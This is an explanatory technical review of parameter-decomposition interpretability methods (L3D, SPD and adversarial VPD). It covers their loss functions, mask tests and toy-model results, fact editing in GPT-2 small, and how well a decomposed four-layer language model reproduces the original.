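The hardest toy network had four hidden layers and had to square each of its five inputs. L3D found a direction for each input, but the error was 32 per cent. Much of this error probably came from the settings, because the team kept 10 per cent of the directions in every experiment, and 10 per cent of five is only half a direction per example.

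Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on a real transformer, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They decomposed one attention block into 100 directions, using 10,000 snippets of 16 tokens each. They chose attention because SAEs have trouble with it. One direction had its largest effect after "Thank", on the prediction of "you", and another after "Once upon", on the prediction of "a". The team judged most of the directions interpretable, but based this only on reading the examples that each direction affected most.

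The error was 40 per cent in a run with little compute and almost no tuning. This error is measured on gradients rather than predictions, so we can't compare it with the increase in cross-entropy loss caused by an SAE. The error was lower, at 23 per cent, for a block of a small image-recognition network, but the directions found there seemed harder to interpret and 40 per cent of them were never used.

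A gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the weights, but in the squaring network it was also a good guide to larger ones. Moving the weights a long way along one direction still affected mostly the right output. Chrisman and colleagues suspect this works because large networks have more weights than they need, and doubt it holds for every circuit. They also ask whether their definition of a circuit leaves out mechanisms that every output depends on.

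### SPD: predicting what can be removed

SPD returned to splitting the weights themselves, but into smaller parts. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents. An MLP matrix in the four-layer language model has 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million. Each of its subcomponents needs only a read vector and a write vector, which total 3,840 numbers. So 10,000 subcomponents take at most about 38 million numbers, while 10,000 APD parts would take 280 billion. However, SPD splits any mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers into pieces, which somebody has to group afterwards.

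SPD also replaces attributions with a prediction. Each subcomponent gets its own tiny neural network, which takes one number as input: the dot product of the read vector with the incoming activation. It outputs the subcomponent's causal importance g, from 0 to 1. The tiny network learns to make this prediction because SPD constantly tests it. At each step SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

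m = g + (1 − g) × r

A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on. If g is 0.6, the mask falls between 0.6 and 1, and if g is 0, it falls between 0 and 1. SPD then runs the network with all the masks applied and compares its output with the original output.

In the earlier example, one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only tests complete removal could wrongly give both an importance of 0. With random masks of, say, 0.9 and 0.2, they contribute 2.7 and −0.6. The output is then off by 2.1, so training has to raise their importance.

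The full loss has four terms:

loss = faithfulness + β₁ × (error with all matrices masked) + β₂ × (error with one matrix masked) + β₃ × Σ gᵖ

The second term is noisy because it disturbs the whole network at once, and the third gives training a steadier signal. The last term penalizes importance. Without it, SPD could set every g to 1 and never make an error. One random set of masks per training step was enough in the experiments.

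### Why SPD dropped gradient attributions

Gradient attributions can be far too small when an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token, as in the earlier example. Suppose the head chooses between two tokens, and one part of the weights gives the first token a lead of 10 points in the head's scores. If nothing else separates the tokens, the head puts 99.995 per cent of its attention on the first. The gradient estimate of the effect of removing that part is a drop of only 0.05 percentage points. In fact the tokens would tie and the attention would fall to 50 per cent, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

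Such an error would distort APD's training as well as its scores. APD uses attributions to select parts, then trains those parts to reproduce the output, so a wrong attribution makes it train the wrong parts. The minimality loss doesn't update the correct part while it is unselected, so that loss can't correct the mistake. In SPD, a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is still partly on in most runs, so it keeps receiving updates.

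Bushnaq and colleagues give two other reasons for SPD's greater stability. First, users no longer have to guess how many parts an input needs. They still have to set the penalty β₃, but the results depend on it much less. Second, SPD's subcomponents have rank one from the start, so it doesn't need a simplicity loss, the likely cause of shrinkage.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiments cannot separate them because SPD changed the size of the parts, how they were selected and how their importance was measured all at once. Rank-one parts had already helped APD, so SPD's better results do not show how much of the gain came from giving up gradient attributions.

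### SPD's results on toy models

The results were clearly better. In the table, "direction" is the average cosine similarity to the true columns and "length" is the ratio of the lengths, and both should be 1.

| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | direction 0.998, length 0.893 | direction 1.000, length 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | direction 0.996, length 0.935 | direction 1.000, length 1.010 |
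| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | failed | direction 1.000, length 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | failed | direction 1.000, length 1.031 |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | found all 100, with some mixing | found all 100, without the mixing |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | found them, with more mixing | found all 100 |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | could not handle more than two layers | found all 102 |

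The models that include an identity matrix are a test for feature splitting. An identity matrix passes its input on unchanged, and the models use it for every input. A transcoder could split this step into more and more specialised latents as its dictionary grew. In the smaller model, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the identity matrix but used only two, the minimum for a matrix of rank two, and the other 18 shrank to almost nothing. This supports the claim that parameter decomposition resists feature splitting, although an identity matrix is about the simplest possible case.

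SPD and APD gave different results for the network with 50 neurons. Both split its MLP input matrix into one part per function. APD also split the output matrix by function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were active together, in effect one large part. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because the number of parts per input was badly chosen. If so, APD's earlier success on this model was partly an artefact of its settings, and nobody noticed until a second method gave a different result. Such a mistake would be harder to catch on a real language model, where nobody knows the right answer.

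In the one-layer network, SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, so the number it found in the input matrix is weak evidence. The deeper networks provide better evidence, because SPD started with 400 or 500 subcomponents and still ended up with one group per function, each spread over all the layers. But the results for these networks depended on the random seed, and Bushnaq and colleagues could only suggest unlucky starting values as a reason.

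Goodfire, which now employed the team, described SPD's remaining limitations in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. SPD still needed a way to group subcomponents into larger mechanisms, it required considerable compute, and the team had only tested it on models where they knew what to look for.

### A two-layer transformer

Independent researchers Christensen and Smith (2025) were the first to apply SPD to transformers, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They began by changing how SPD predicts importance. In the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows. But if both occurrences produce the same activation, SPD's tiny networks must give them the same importance. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer, so the prediction could depend on the other tokens and their positions. With sequences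 of 1,024 tokens, the added layer slowed training from 9 or 10 steps per second to 6.

Their first model was an attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer. In its task, a special token S appears somewhere in a sequence of 64 tokens and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed S the first time. In the sequence "A F S Q B … S", the answer is Q. A model can solve this in two steps. The first layer uses information from the previous position to mark Q as following S. The second layer uses that mark to locate Q and copies its identity to the final position. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head, and larger language models have it too.

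SPD recovered both steps. Each matrix had 100 subcomponents, but five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one each. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time. This matrix has to transmit which of 128 possible tokens came after S, and a single subcomponent can write only along one line.

Christensen and Smith also found how Q attends to the token one place before it. The single subcomponent in the first layer's key matrix matches each token's key to the next position. When they removed the position information from Q's query, Q's attention to S fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

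With the masks set to the predicted importances, the output was nearly identical to the original (KL divergence of about 0.0001). The attention patterns matched less well, with a KL divergence of 0.002 in the second layer and 0.385 in the first, probably because training counted only the prediction at the final token, which left attention at irrelevant positions free to change. A decomposition can therefore reproduce the output almost perfectly while the computation inside the network differs, at least where the training loss does not constrain it.

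### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith then turned to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They decomposed it over only two sentences, both of which the model completes correctly: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

With so little data, SPD can easily find a very sparse decomposition that explains nothing about GPT-2. Most of GPT-2's weights are irrelevant to these sentences, so SPD could use them to build new mechanisms, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that simply write "golf". Christensen and Smith often saw something like this, with one layer doing too much of the computation. They added losses computed with only a random selection of the matrices replaced and the rest of GPT-2 left intact. Parts of an invented mechanism may then be missing, and the remaining parts may clash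 with the original weights.

The two sentences needed 96 subcomponents in total, which Christensen and Smith describe as a 99 per cent reduction in size. They warn against comparing this with pruning results, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents spreads its attention evenly instead of switching off.

Three of the subcomponents, all in the first layer's MLP, were active only on the athletes' names: two on parts of "Kobe Bryant" and one on "Woods". Christensen and Smith removed the corresponding directions from GPT-2's weights. This sharply reduced the probability of the correct sport but left a set of 100 other facts largely unaffected. For Bryant, they had to remove the directions for both his first name and his surname to get the full effect. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had broken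 the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

This is good evidence that SPD can find small pieces of a real model's weights with a specific effect, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 stores the facts in those pieces. Earlier research had shown that one can edit a fact in a layer that does not store it. Christensen and Smith confirmed this for Bryant by switching off the entire MLP where editing works best, after which GPT-2 still gave his sport correctly. They could not run the same check on the first MLP, because GPT-2 stops working without it.

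Christensen and Smith also did not measure how well the decomposition works on any other text, whether by CE degradation or L0, and did not compare it with an SAE or transcoder. They call their evaluation qualitative and specific to the task. The unused subcomponents had no role in either sentence, so the experiment gives no evidence about the rest of GPT-2. In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe such work as covering parts of a larger model. They add that it lacked two losses they consider crucial, one that searches for the most damaging masks and one that favours simpler computation.

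## How does adversarial parameter decomposition work?

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, predicted importances and masks that test the predictions. SPD's random masks were enough for many toy models, but Bushnaq and colleagues found faults in language models that had not appeared in the toy models. VPD's two main additions are a loss based on the most damaging masks an optimiser can find and a penalty on subcomponents that the model needs too often.

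### Subcomponents and a remainder

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product UVᵀ is one subcomponent. The remainder Δ is W minus the sum of the subcomponents, so the subcomponents and Δ add up to exactly W throughout training. SPD only trained the sum of its subcomponents to approximate W, and left any difference out of its test runs.

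Some remainder may be unavoidable. The model's query and key matrices are 768 by 768, and the team gave each of them 512 rank-one subcomponents. The sum of these subcomponents has a rank of at most 512, so if the original matrix has a higher rank, there must be a remainder.

Unexplained computation could therefore hide in Δ. To prevent this, VPD fixes the remainder's causal importance at 0 and weakens it in test runs like any other unneeded part. If the model relied on something in Δ, its output would change. A separate loss keeps Δ small:

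remainder loss = (1/N) × Σ Δᵢⱼ²

N is the number of weights, and the sum covers every entry of every Δ. In theory, the test runs should make this loss unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because those runs can't test everything, and because Δ can have a high rank and so could hold something much more complicated than a subcomponent.

### Predicting importance

Each of SPD's tiny networks took a single number as input, which is often too little information to predict whether a subcomponent matters. For example, a subcomponent of an attention key matrix matters at one token only if a later token's query matches the key.

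VPD replaces the tiny networks with a single transformer much larger than the model under study. For each token, the transformer takes in the activations entering all 24 weight matrices, or 27,648 numbers, and outputs a causal importance g for each of 38,912 subcomponents. Its attention is bidirectional, so each g can depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

The last step limits every importance to between 0 and 1. With a plain cut-off, a subcomponent stuck at 0 would get no training signal to raise its importance again. VPD therefore still lets through a signal that would raise the importance, but at 1 per cent of its normal strength. SPD had instead let importances fall slightly below 0, which also made some masks negative. Bushnaq and colleagues called this a bug when they announced VPD. It had made SPD split one large component into too many parts when the importance penalty was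 high, and fixing it largely solved the problem.

### Masks and random tests

VPD keeps SPD's mask, m = g + (1 − g) × r, and calls r the source. A test run replaces W with

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ

The remainder has g = 0, so its mask equals its source. Each token has its own masks, so a test run can use different weights at every token.

VPD chooses the sources in two ways. The first is at random, as SPD does:

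stochastic loss = average KL divergence between the outputs with W and with W′, for random r

This loss rises if the importance network gives low importance to subcomponents that the model needs. SPD's second loss masks one matrix at a time, which takes a lot of compute because every matrix needs a separate run. VPD merges it with the first by drawing a number from 1 to 24 for each token and masking that many randomly chosen matrices. This takes one run and covers more kinds of matrix combinations.

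### Parts that cancel

Removing parts together is too weak a test, as the earlier example of parts that add 3 and subtract 3 showed. A network with a single weight shows how much more the other tests can detect. If the weight is 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Suppose a decomposition writes this weight as 1 + 5 − 5 and assigns an importance of 1 to the first part and 0 to the other two. Removing both supposedly unimportant parts causes no error.

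If the masks on these two parts are a and b, the output is 1 + 5a − 5b, so the error is 5(a − b). For random masks between 0 and 1, the average of (a − b)² is 1/6, so the mean squared error is 25/6, or about 4.2. The worst masks, a = 1 and b = 0, keep one part and remove the other, which gives a squared error of 25.

Either kind of mask would expose the problem. Training could then raise both importances to 1, but VPD penalises high importance, so shrinking the two parts to zero gives a lower loss.

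Random masks are much worse at detecting cancellation when it is spread over many parts. Suppose the decomposition has 100 parts of +0.05 and 100 of −0.05 instead of +5 and −5. Removing all 200 still causes no error. Random masks give a mean squared error of only about 0.04, because most of the small errors cancel, but a mask that keeps every positive part and removes every negative one still gives a squared error of 25. That worst case is 600 times the random average, compared with 6 times for two parts, and random sampling would almost never find it. A language model has thousands of subcomponents to mask, so a decomposition can have a low stochastic loss and still fail badly under some masks.

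The stricter test matters because explanations that pass it should combine. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second. If unneeded parts can stay or go in any combination, the two sets together should reproduce the output on both texts. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of the earlier expert-network cheat that uses one made-up component for each training text. Two such components would interfere if both were switched on, so the separate explanations could not be combined into an account of the whole model.

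### How the adversary searches

VPD therefore adds a second loss, in which an optimiser chooses the sources:

adversarial loss = the highest average KL divergence it can find by changing r

Bushnaq and colleagues call this optimiser the adversary. It calculates how the KL divergence changes with each source, then moves all the sources in the direction that increases the divergence. If a source goes below 0 or above 1, the adversary sets it back to that limit. This procedure is projected gradient ascent. In the one-weight example, starting from a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, it would raise a to 1 and lower b to 0. The adversary cannot weaken a subcomponent with an importance of 1.

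The adversary makes three updates per training step and continues from the sources it reached in the previous step, because searching from scratch each time would be slow. These persistent sources belong to positions in the training batch (64 sequences of 512 tokens) and are kept when new text arrives. At the published learning rate, a source moves by roughly 0.01 per update, so going from 0 to 1 takes about 33 training steps, each with different text. This favours masks that do damage on many texts over masks that depend on a quirk of one text.

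Bushnaq and colleagues want this restriction because an adversary with complete freedom would reject decompositions they consider valid. In a network with superposition, unused circuits still add small, harmless amounts of noise to the output. An adversary that could tailor its masks to a single input could remove all the negative noise, leaving the positive noise to add up to a large error.

The example with 200 small parts shows why sharing masks across inputs helps. Suppose each part contributes +0.05 or −0.05, with signs that vary randomly between inputs. The worst mask for one input removes about 100 negative parts and causes a squared error of about 25. On another input, those parts have mixed signs, and removing them causes an average squared error of only 0.25. If the signs didn't vary, the mask would cause the same error on every input, and the decomposition would have a systematic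 fault.

The distinction also matters for editing models. Someone might erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that only biology texts need. The edited model should behave as before on other texts. This removal would match the noise on some unrelated text only by a large coincidence, and the damage would be limited to that text. A systematic fault, however, could spoil the edit on many texts.

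Persistent sources take little compute, but training could trap the adversary in a poor solution, where it finds no damaging masks even though some exist. The adversarial loss would then be misleadingly low. For evaluation, the team therefore starts with new sources for every batch, shares each subcomponent's source across the batch, and allows more updates. With enough updates, this search still finds masks that break the published decomposition.

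Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model. That is reasonable for a particular edit, but the standard then depends on the use, so we cannot use one number to certify a decomposition as faithful for every purpose.

### Penalties on importance and frequency

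As in SPD, a penalty on importance stops training from simply setting every g to 1:

importance loss = (1/T) × Σ gᵖ

T is the number of tokens in the batch, and the sum covers every subcomponent at every token. The power p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 1 always adds 1 to the sum. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 at the start, so training can adjust small values easily. By the end it adds about 0.4, which pushes small values to exactly 0.

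A power above 1 would be a poor choice for an SAE because training could reward needless splitting. With a squared penalty, one latent with a strength of 1 adds 1, but two latents with strengths of 0.5 add only 0.5 in total. In SPD and VPD, splitting a needed subcomponent in half would increase the penalty, as Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out for SPD, because both halves would be fully needed.

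Even with the importance loss, a subcomponent may not be simple, because a rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated circuits if they share a read or write vector. Suppose circuit A reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 2), while circuit B reads (0, 1) and also writes (1, 2). Their sum reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 2), which is still rank-one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such sharing in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when the dot product of its read vector with the input was positive and another when it was negative.

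Separating circuits A and B does not lower the importance loss. If A is needed at 100 tokens in a batch and B at 100 others, the subcomponent they share is needed at 200 tokens. Splitting it gives two subcomponents needed at 100 tokens each, so the total is the same. If the circuits are sometimes needed together, splitting it raises the total.

VPD therefore adds a penalty that rises slightly faster than the number of tokens at which a subcomponent is needed:

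frequency loss = (1/T) × Σ s × log₂(1 + s)

Here s is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent across the batch, and the outer sum covers all subcomponents. If every importance is 0 or 1, s is the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. Leaving aside the division by T, the shared subcomponent has a penalty of 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. After the split, the total is 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,332, so separating the circuits lowers the penalty by about 13 per cent.

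The benefit of splitting disappears if A and B often work together. The published settings give the frequency loss half the weight of the importance loss. With those weights, splitting lowers the total loss in this example only if the model needs both circuits together at fewer than about 18 tokens. If circuits are used at every token, splitting them always increases it. In a discussion under the announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues accepted that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all were active everywhere, but noted that it can still find individual subcomponents that almost every token needs.

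The logarithm can be justified in terms of description length. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers causes a small error each time the model uses it, so the total error grows with frequency of use. Keeping that total below a fixed limit requires more precise numbers, and the extra bits grow with the logarithm of the frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best one. Low rank and rare use are both stand-ins for simplicity, and nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

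### The full loss

Training minimises the weighted sum of the five losses. In the published run it was

loss = 0.5 × adversarial + 0.5 × stochastic + 0.0002 × importance + 0.0001 × frequency + 10,000,000 × remainder

The stochastic loss is still useful with the adversary because it keeps training from stalling early on and prevents the decomposition from improving in the worst case at the expense of the average case.

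After 400 steps that only fit the subcomponents to the weights, each of the 400,000 main training steps works as follows:

1. The original model processes a batch of text, and the importance network predicts g from its activations.
2. The model runs with random masks to give the stochastic loss.
3. The adversary updates its sources twice, and the model runs with the resulting masks to give the adversarial loss. The same run provides the adversary's third update.
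4. Training adjusts the read vectors, write vectors and importance network to lower the total loss.

A loss term's weight doesn't indicate how much the term matters. At the end of training, the remainder loss was only 2.4 millionths before weighting, but its weight was so large that it contributed about 24 of the total loss of 24.6. Even so, the team found that its exact weight made little difference. The results were much more sensitive to the importance weight. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

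Applying VPD to a new model still requires a good deal of trial and error. Six settings usually need adjusting, and the importance weight and the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary take the most tuning.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* argues that subcomponents with the four properties described earlier must reflect real computational structure. The paper makes a weaker claim, calling them strong candidates for the network's mechanisms. The weaker claim is justified because training meets the conditions only approximately and uses proxy measures of simplicity.

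### Training without the adversary

To test what the adversary contributes, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same language model again without the adversarial loss, keeping the rest of the training configuration the same. The version with the adversary had a lower cross-entropy loss, especially when the sources were small. For decompositions trained without an adversary, a search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

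When the sources are small, the test run removes almost all of every unimportant subcomponent. Training with random sources rarely covers this case, because random sources leave unimportant subcomponents half on on average, and the chance that 1,000 independent ones are all below 0.1 is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A decomposition could therefore come to rely on about half of the unimportant material being present. The adversary can push many sources towards 0 together, which probably explains why it helps so much when sources are small.

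This is useful evidence because removing everything unimportant is a natural test that doesn't involve an adversary. However, the comparison covers only one model, and part of the improvement could come from higher importances. Adversarial training penalizes every subcomponent that the importance network wrongly treats as unneeded, so it may keep more subcomponents, and a run that keeps more will usually reproduce the model better. A comparison at equal L0 would separate these effects. The control also keeps the frequency loss and the larger importance network, so it doesn't measure how much those changes contributed.

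When Bushnaq and colleagues later looked for the subcomponents behind particular predictions, adversarial masks also seemed important for identifying the ones the model really needed. They think this casts doubt on most other methods for finding small subnetworks, since those methods test random removals or remove as much as possible.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

SPD had no procedure for grouping subcomponents, and its toy models did not need one because their mechanisms were known. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a clustering algorithm that looks for the grouping with the shortest description:

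cost = Σ s × (log₂ k + α × R)

The sum covers k groups. For each group, R is the number of subcomponents, and s is the number of tokens at which at least one of them has an importance above 0.01. Each time a group is active, naming it takes log₂ k bits. The second term represents the length of the description of the group's contents, and α sets the weight of that length.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so naming one takes about 13.3 bits, and let α be 1. Two subcomponents are each active at 100 tokens, including 90 where both are active. If they are kept separate, their total description length is 2 × 100 × (13.3 + 1), or about 2,860. If they are merged, the group is active at 110 tokens and the description length falls to 110 × (13.3 + 2), or about 1,680. If they were never active together, the merged group would be active at 200 tokens and the description length would rise to about 3,060,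 so they should stay separate.

With these settings and 100 groups, merging two groups is worthwhile once they are active together at more than about 13 per cent of the tokens where either is active. A larger α raises the overlap required. The team did not tune α carefully, so a better choice could change the groups.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time to minimize an objective. It usually picks at random from the few merges that give the lowest objective, because always taking the lowest could lead to a poor grouping that later merges can't undo. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective.

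Because the algorithm counts only activity at the same token, it can miss mechanisms that span several tokens. For example, the query and key subcomponents of an induction head may never be active at the same position. Clustering after training also makes the adversarial test stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents form one mechanism, the adversary can still remove one and keep the other, even though they would end up in the same component. It is unclear whether this causes much trouble in practice.

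Another way to decide which subcomponents belong together is Fisher similarity, which uses gradients to compare how small changes to two subcomponents would affect the model's output. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested this at Goodfire by keeping decompositions fixed and changing only the similarity measure used to group their subcomponents. He predicted that Fisher similarity would do better than coactivation, which measures how often two subcomponents are important together.

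The result was the opposite. Mayner scored each grouping against the known mechanisms on 20 decompositions of toy networks, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Coactivation scored 0.99 and Fisher similarity −0.01. K-FAC, which combines gradients with the activations entering each matrix, scored 0.25. These networks suit coactivation because the parts of one function are needed on the same inputs. On 27 artificial decompositions where coactivation carried no useful signal, Fisher similarity scored 0.36 and coactivation about 0, but Mayner attributes this to how he built that test.

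Mayner also compared groupings on the 67-million-parameter language model, where nobody knows the correct groups. He measured how closely the model's predictions matched the original's when only some groups were switched on. Coactivation did better than Fisher similarity, K-FAC and a third gradient-based measure. On 16 prompts about possessive pronouns, the coactivation groups also restored much more of the model's ability to predict the right word than those from K-FAC or the third measure. However, the gradient-based groups disturbed unrelated text less. These results support using coactivation for this model, but don't establish that the resulting groups are the model's true mechanisms.

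Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clusters in their analysis, because they could usually interpret subcomponents individually. Most of their findings about the language model therefore concern rank-one pieces of single matrices.

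## How well does the decomposed language model reproduce the original?

If a decomposition has found the parts that a model uses on an input, switching on only those parts should nearly reproduce the model's predictions. If the predictions don't match, some parts are missing or wrong, though a good match doesn't prove that the parts are the right ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran this check on their VPD decomposition with several kinds of masks. Most masks raised the loss only slightly, but a long enough adversarial search could still find masks that severely degraded the predictions.

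### The model and its parts

The model is the four-layer transformer described earlier, with 67 million parameters. VPD decomposed the 28 million in its 24 weight matrices, but not the table that converts tokens to vectors, which the model also uses in reverse to turn its final vectors into predictions. The team trained the model for 100,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its final loss was 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7 per cent for the correct next token, out of 50,277 possibilities.

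VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The average token needed 205 of them, about 2 per cent of the living subcomponents and an average of eight or nine per matrix. The second layer had 848 living subcomponents and used 19 per token, while the last layer had 3,472 and used 92.

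A subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix contains 3,840. The 205 active subcomponents therefore contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, or 1 to 3 per cent of the 28 million weights. All the living subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as there are weights, so the decomposition gives a short description of what happens at one token but not of the whole model.

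### Loss under different masks

The table shows the loss on text held back for evaluation. In every row except the first, the subcomponents replace all 24 matrices at once, without the remainder Δ.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
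| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With all subcomponents active, the loss is almost unchanged, so they add up to something very close to the original weights. This is the easiest test because it doesn't depend on VPD correctly identifying which subcomponents matter.

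Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 is a better test of that. It raises the loss by 0.23, which means the correct next token typically gets about 79 per cent of the probability the original model gives it. Also dropping those with an importance of 0.1 or less adds only another 0.01 to the loss, so they contribute very little.

Completely removing the subcomponents labeled unimportant raises the loss by 0.10 more than weakening them at random. The two losses would be the same if these subcomponents made no difference, so together they must contribute something useful, or at least something the rest of the decomposition depends on.

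The training procedure partly explains the gap. VPD trains on random and adversarial masks, but never specifically on the run that keeps only the important subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding this run to the training loss would make its score almost perfect. They left it out because a false decomposition, such as one into the made-up expert networks described earlier, could achieve the same score. The loss of 2.94 is therefore more informative than a lower loss obtained by training on this run directly would be.

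The activations inside the network match less closely. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the squared difference between the activations in the masked and original networks. It was 0.41 with random masks and 0.85 with the importances as masks. Adding a loss for these activations to VPD's training lowered the random-mask figure only to 0.33. They argue that a perfect match would be undesirable because it would reproduce noise from superposition that has no effect on the output. That is plausible, but some of the error could also come from useful computation that the decomposition gets wrong, and an average doesn't separate the two.

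The team also compared text written by the model under different masks and judged it similar to the original's in most cases.

### Why a small rise in loss can undo most of training

The last column of the table converts each loss into a share of the original model's training. Bushnaq and colleagues looked up when the original model had the same loss during training. It reached 2.94 after 11.8 per cent of its training, or about 11,800 steps. The other 88,200 steps lowered the loss by only 0.23, so a decomposition that adds 0.23 returns the loss to its level at that point.

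An untrained model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln(50,277), or about 10.8. Training lowered this by about 8.1, and all but 0.23 of the improvement came in the first 11.8 per cent of the run. The decomposition with only its important parts therefore preserves 97 per cent of the original model's performance if measured by improvement in loss, but 12 per cent if measured by the training compute needed to reach the same loss.

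Both figures are correct, but 97 per cent makes the decomposition look better than it is. Even a very crude model gets most of the improvement, because it is easy to learn which tokens are common and which often follow each other. The 12 per cent figure shows how much slow progress from late in training the decomposition loses.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a comparable published figure for only one other method, an SAE that recovered about 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute after replacing activations at a single layer. VPD replaced every matrix and recovered 8 to 27 per cent of the original model's compute under the masks that remove or weaken unimportant parts. The researchers consider the comparison favourable to VPD but note that it assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

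That assumption probably makes VPD look worse than it should. The small model was trained on about 780 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. Its loss curve was therefore very flat by the end, so even a tiny rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in training compute.

Reading the figure off a single training run has the opposite effect. The team gradually lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value over the run, and models usually improve as the rate falls. A separate run of 11,800 steps with its own complete schedule would probably have ended below 2.94, so reaching 2.94 would have taken less compute and VPD's true figure would be lower. The comparison with GPT-4 is too rough to show which method is better, because the two errors have opposite effects of unknown size and the two models differ so much in size.

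### What an adversary can do

Random masks can miss the worst combinations, so Bushnaq and colleagues also searched adversarially for the most damaging masks on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each. They measured damage as the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
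| 320 | 40.22 |

At a KL divergence of 0.83, tokens that are likely under the original model typically keep about 44 per cent of their probability. The model is clearly damaged but still works to some extent, and the team found that the text it generated was not complete nonsense. For comparison, applying random masks to a random selection of the matrices gave a KL divergence of 0.24.

The figures for 160 and 320 steps are much larger. If the original model's uncertainty is about equal to its loss, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of about 10.8 − 2.7 = 8.1. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than this uniform guess, because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens. According to a footnote in Goodfire's paper, setting all 24 matrices to zero produces a KL divergence of about 67. The adversary reaches more than half that value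 without fully removing any subcomponent that VPD considers fully important.

### Is complete robustness too much to ask?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not stay accurate under every possible mask, because an adversary can choose one that makes harmless interference from unused circuits add up to a large error.

This is a good argument against an adversary that can choose a new mask for every input. The adversary in the table has much less freedom, because it must use one setting per subcomponent for the entire batch. The batch has 65,536 tokens and the adversary has only about 39,000 settings, so it can't tune a mask to the noise at each token separately.

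A simple model gives an idea of how much difference this makes. Suppose that N unneeded parts each add either +a or −a to an output, and that the signs vary independently across T tokens. Removing all the parts causes an average squared error of N × a². A mask tuned to one token can remove the half of the parts with the same sign, which raises the squared error at that token to about N² × a² / 4. For one mask shared by all the tokens, a standard result about random matrices limits the average squared error to roughly

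N × a² × (1 + √(N/T))²

With N = 38,912 and T = 65,536, the shared mask can cause at most about 3.1 times as much damage as removing everything, while a mask tuned to one token can cause almost 10,000 times as much.

For small errors, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared error. Removing everything unimportant raises the loss by 0.23, so the KL divergence should also be about 0.23 if the original model's probabilities are well calibrated. Tripling that gives about 0.7. Independent interference could therefore explain most of the damage after 20 steps, but not a KL divergence of 25 or 40.

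This model simplifies a real network. Neighbouring tokens are related, so their interference is not fully independent. Later layers can also amplify a moderate disturbance, which could explain the jump from 3.84 to 25.26 between 80 and 160 steps. Even so, this much damage across 128 texts looks more like the result of a systematic fault than of noise that happened to align. Bushnaq and colleagues say the adversary should find this kind of fault.

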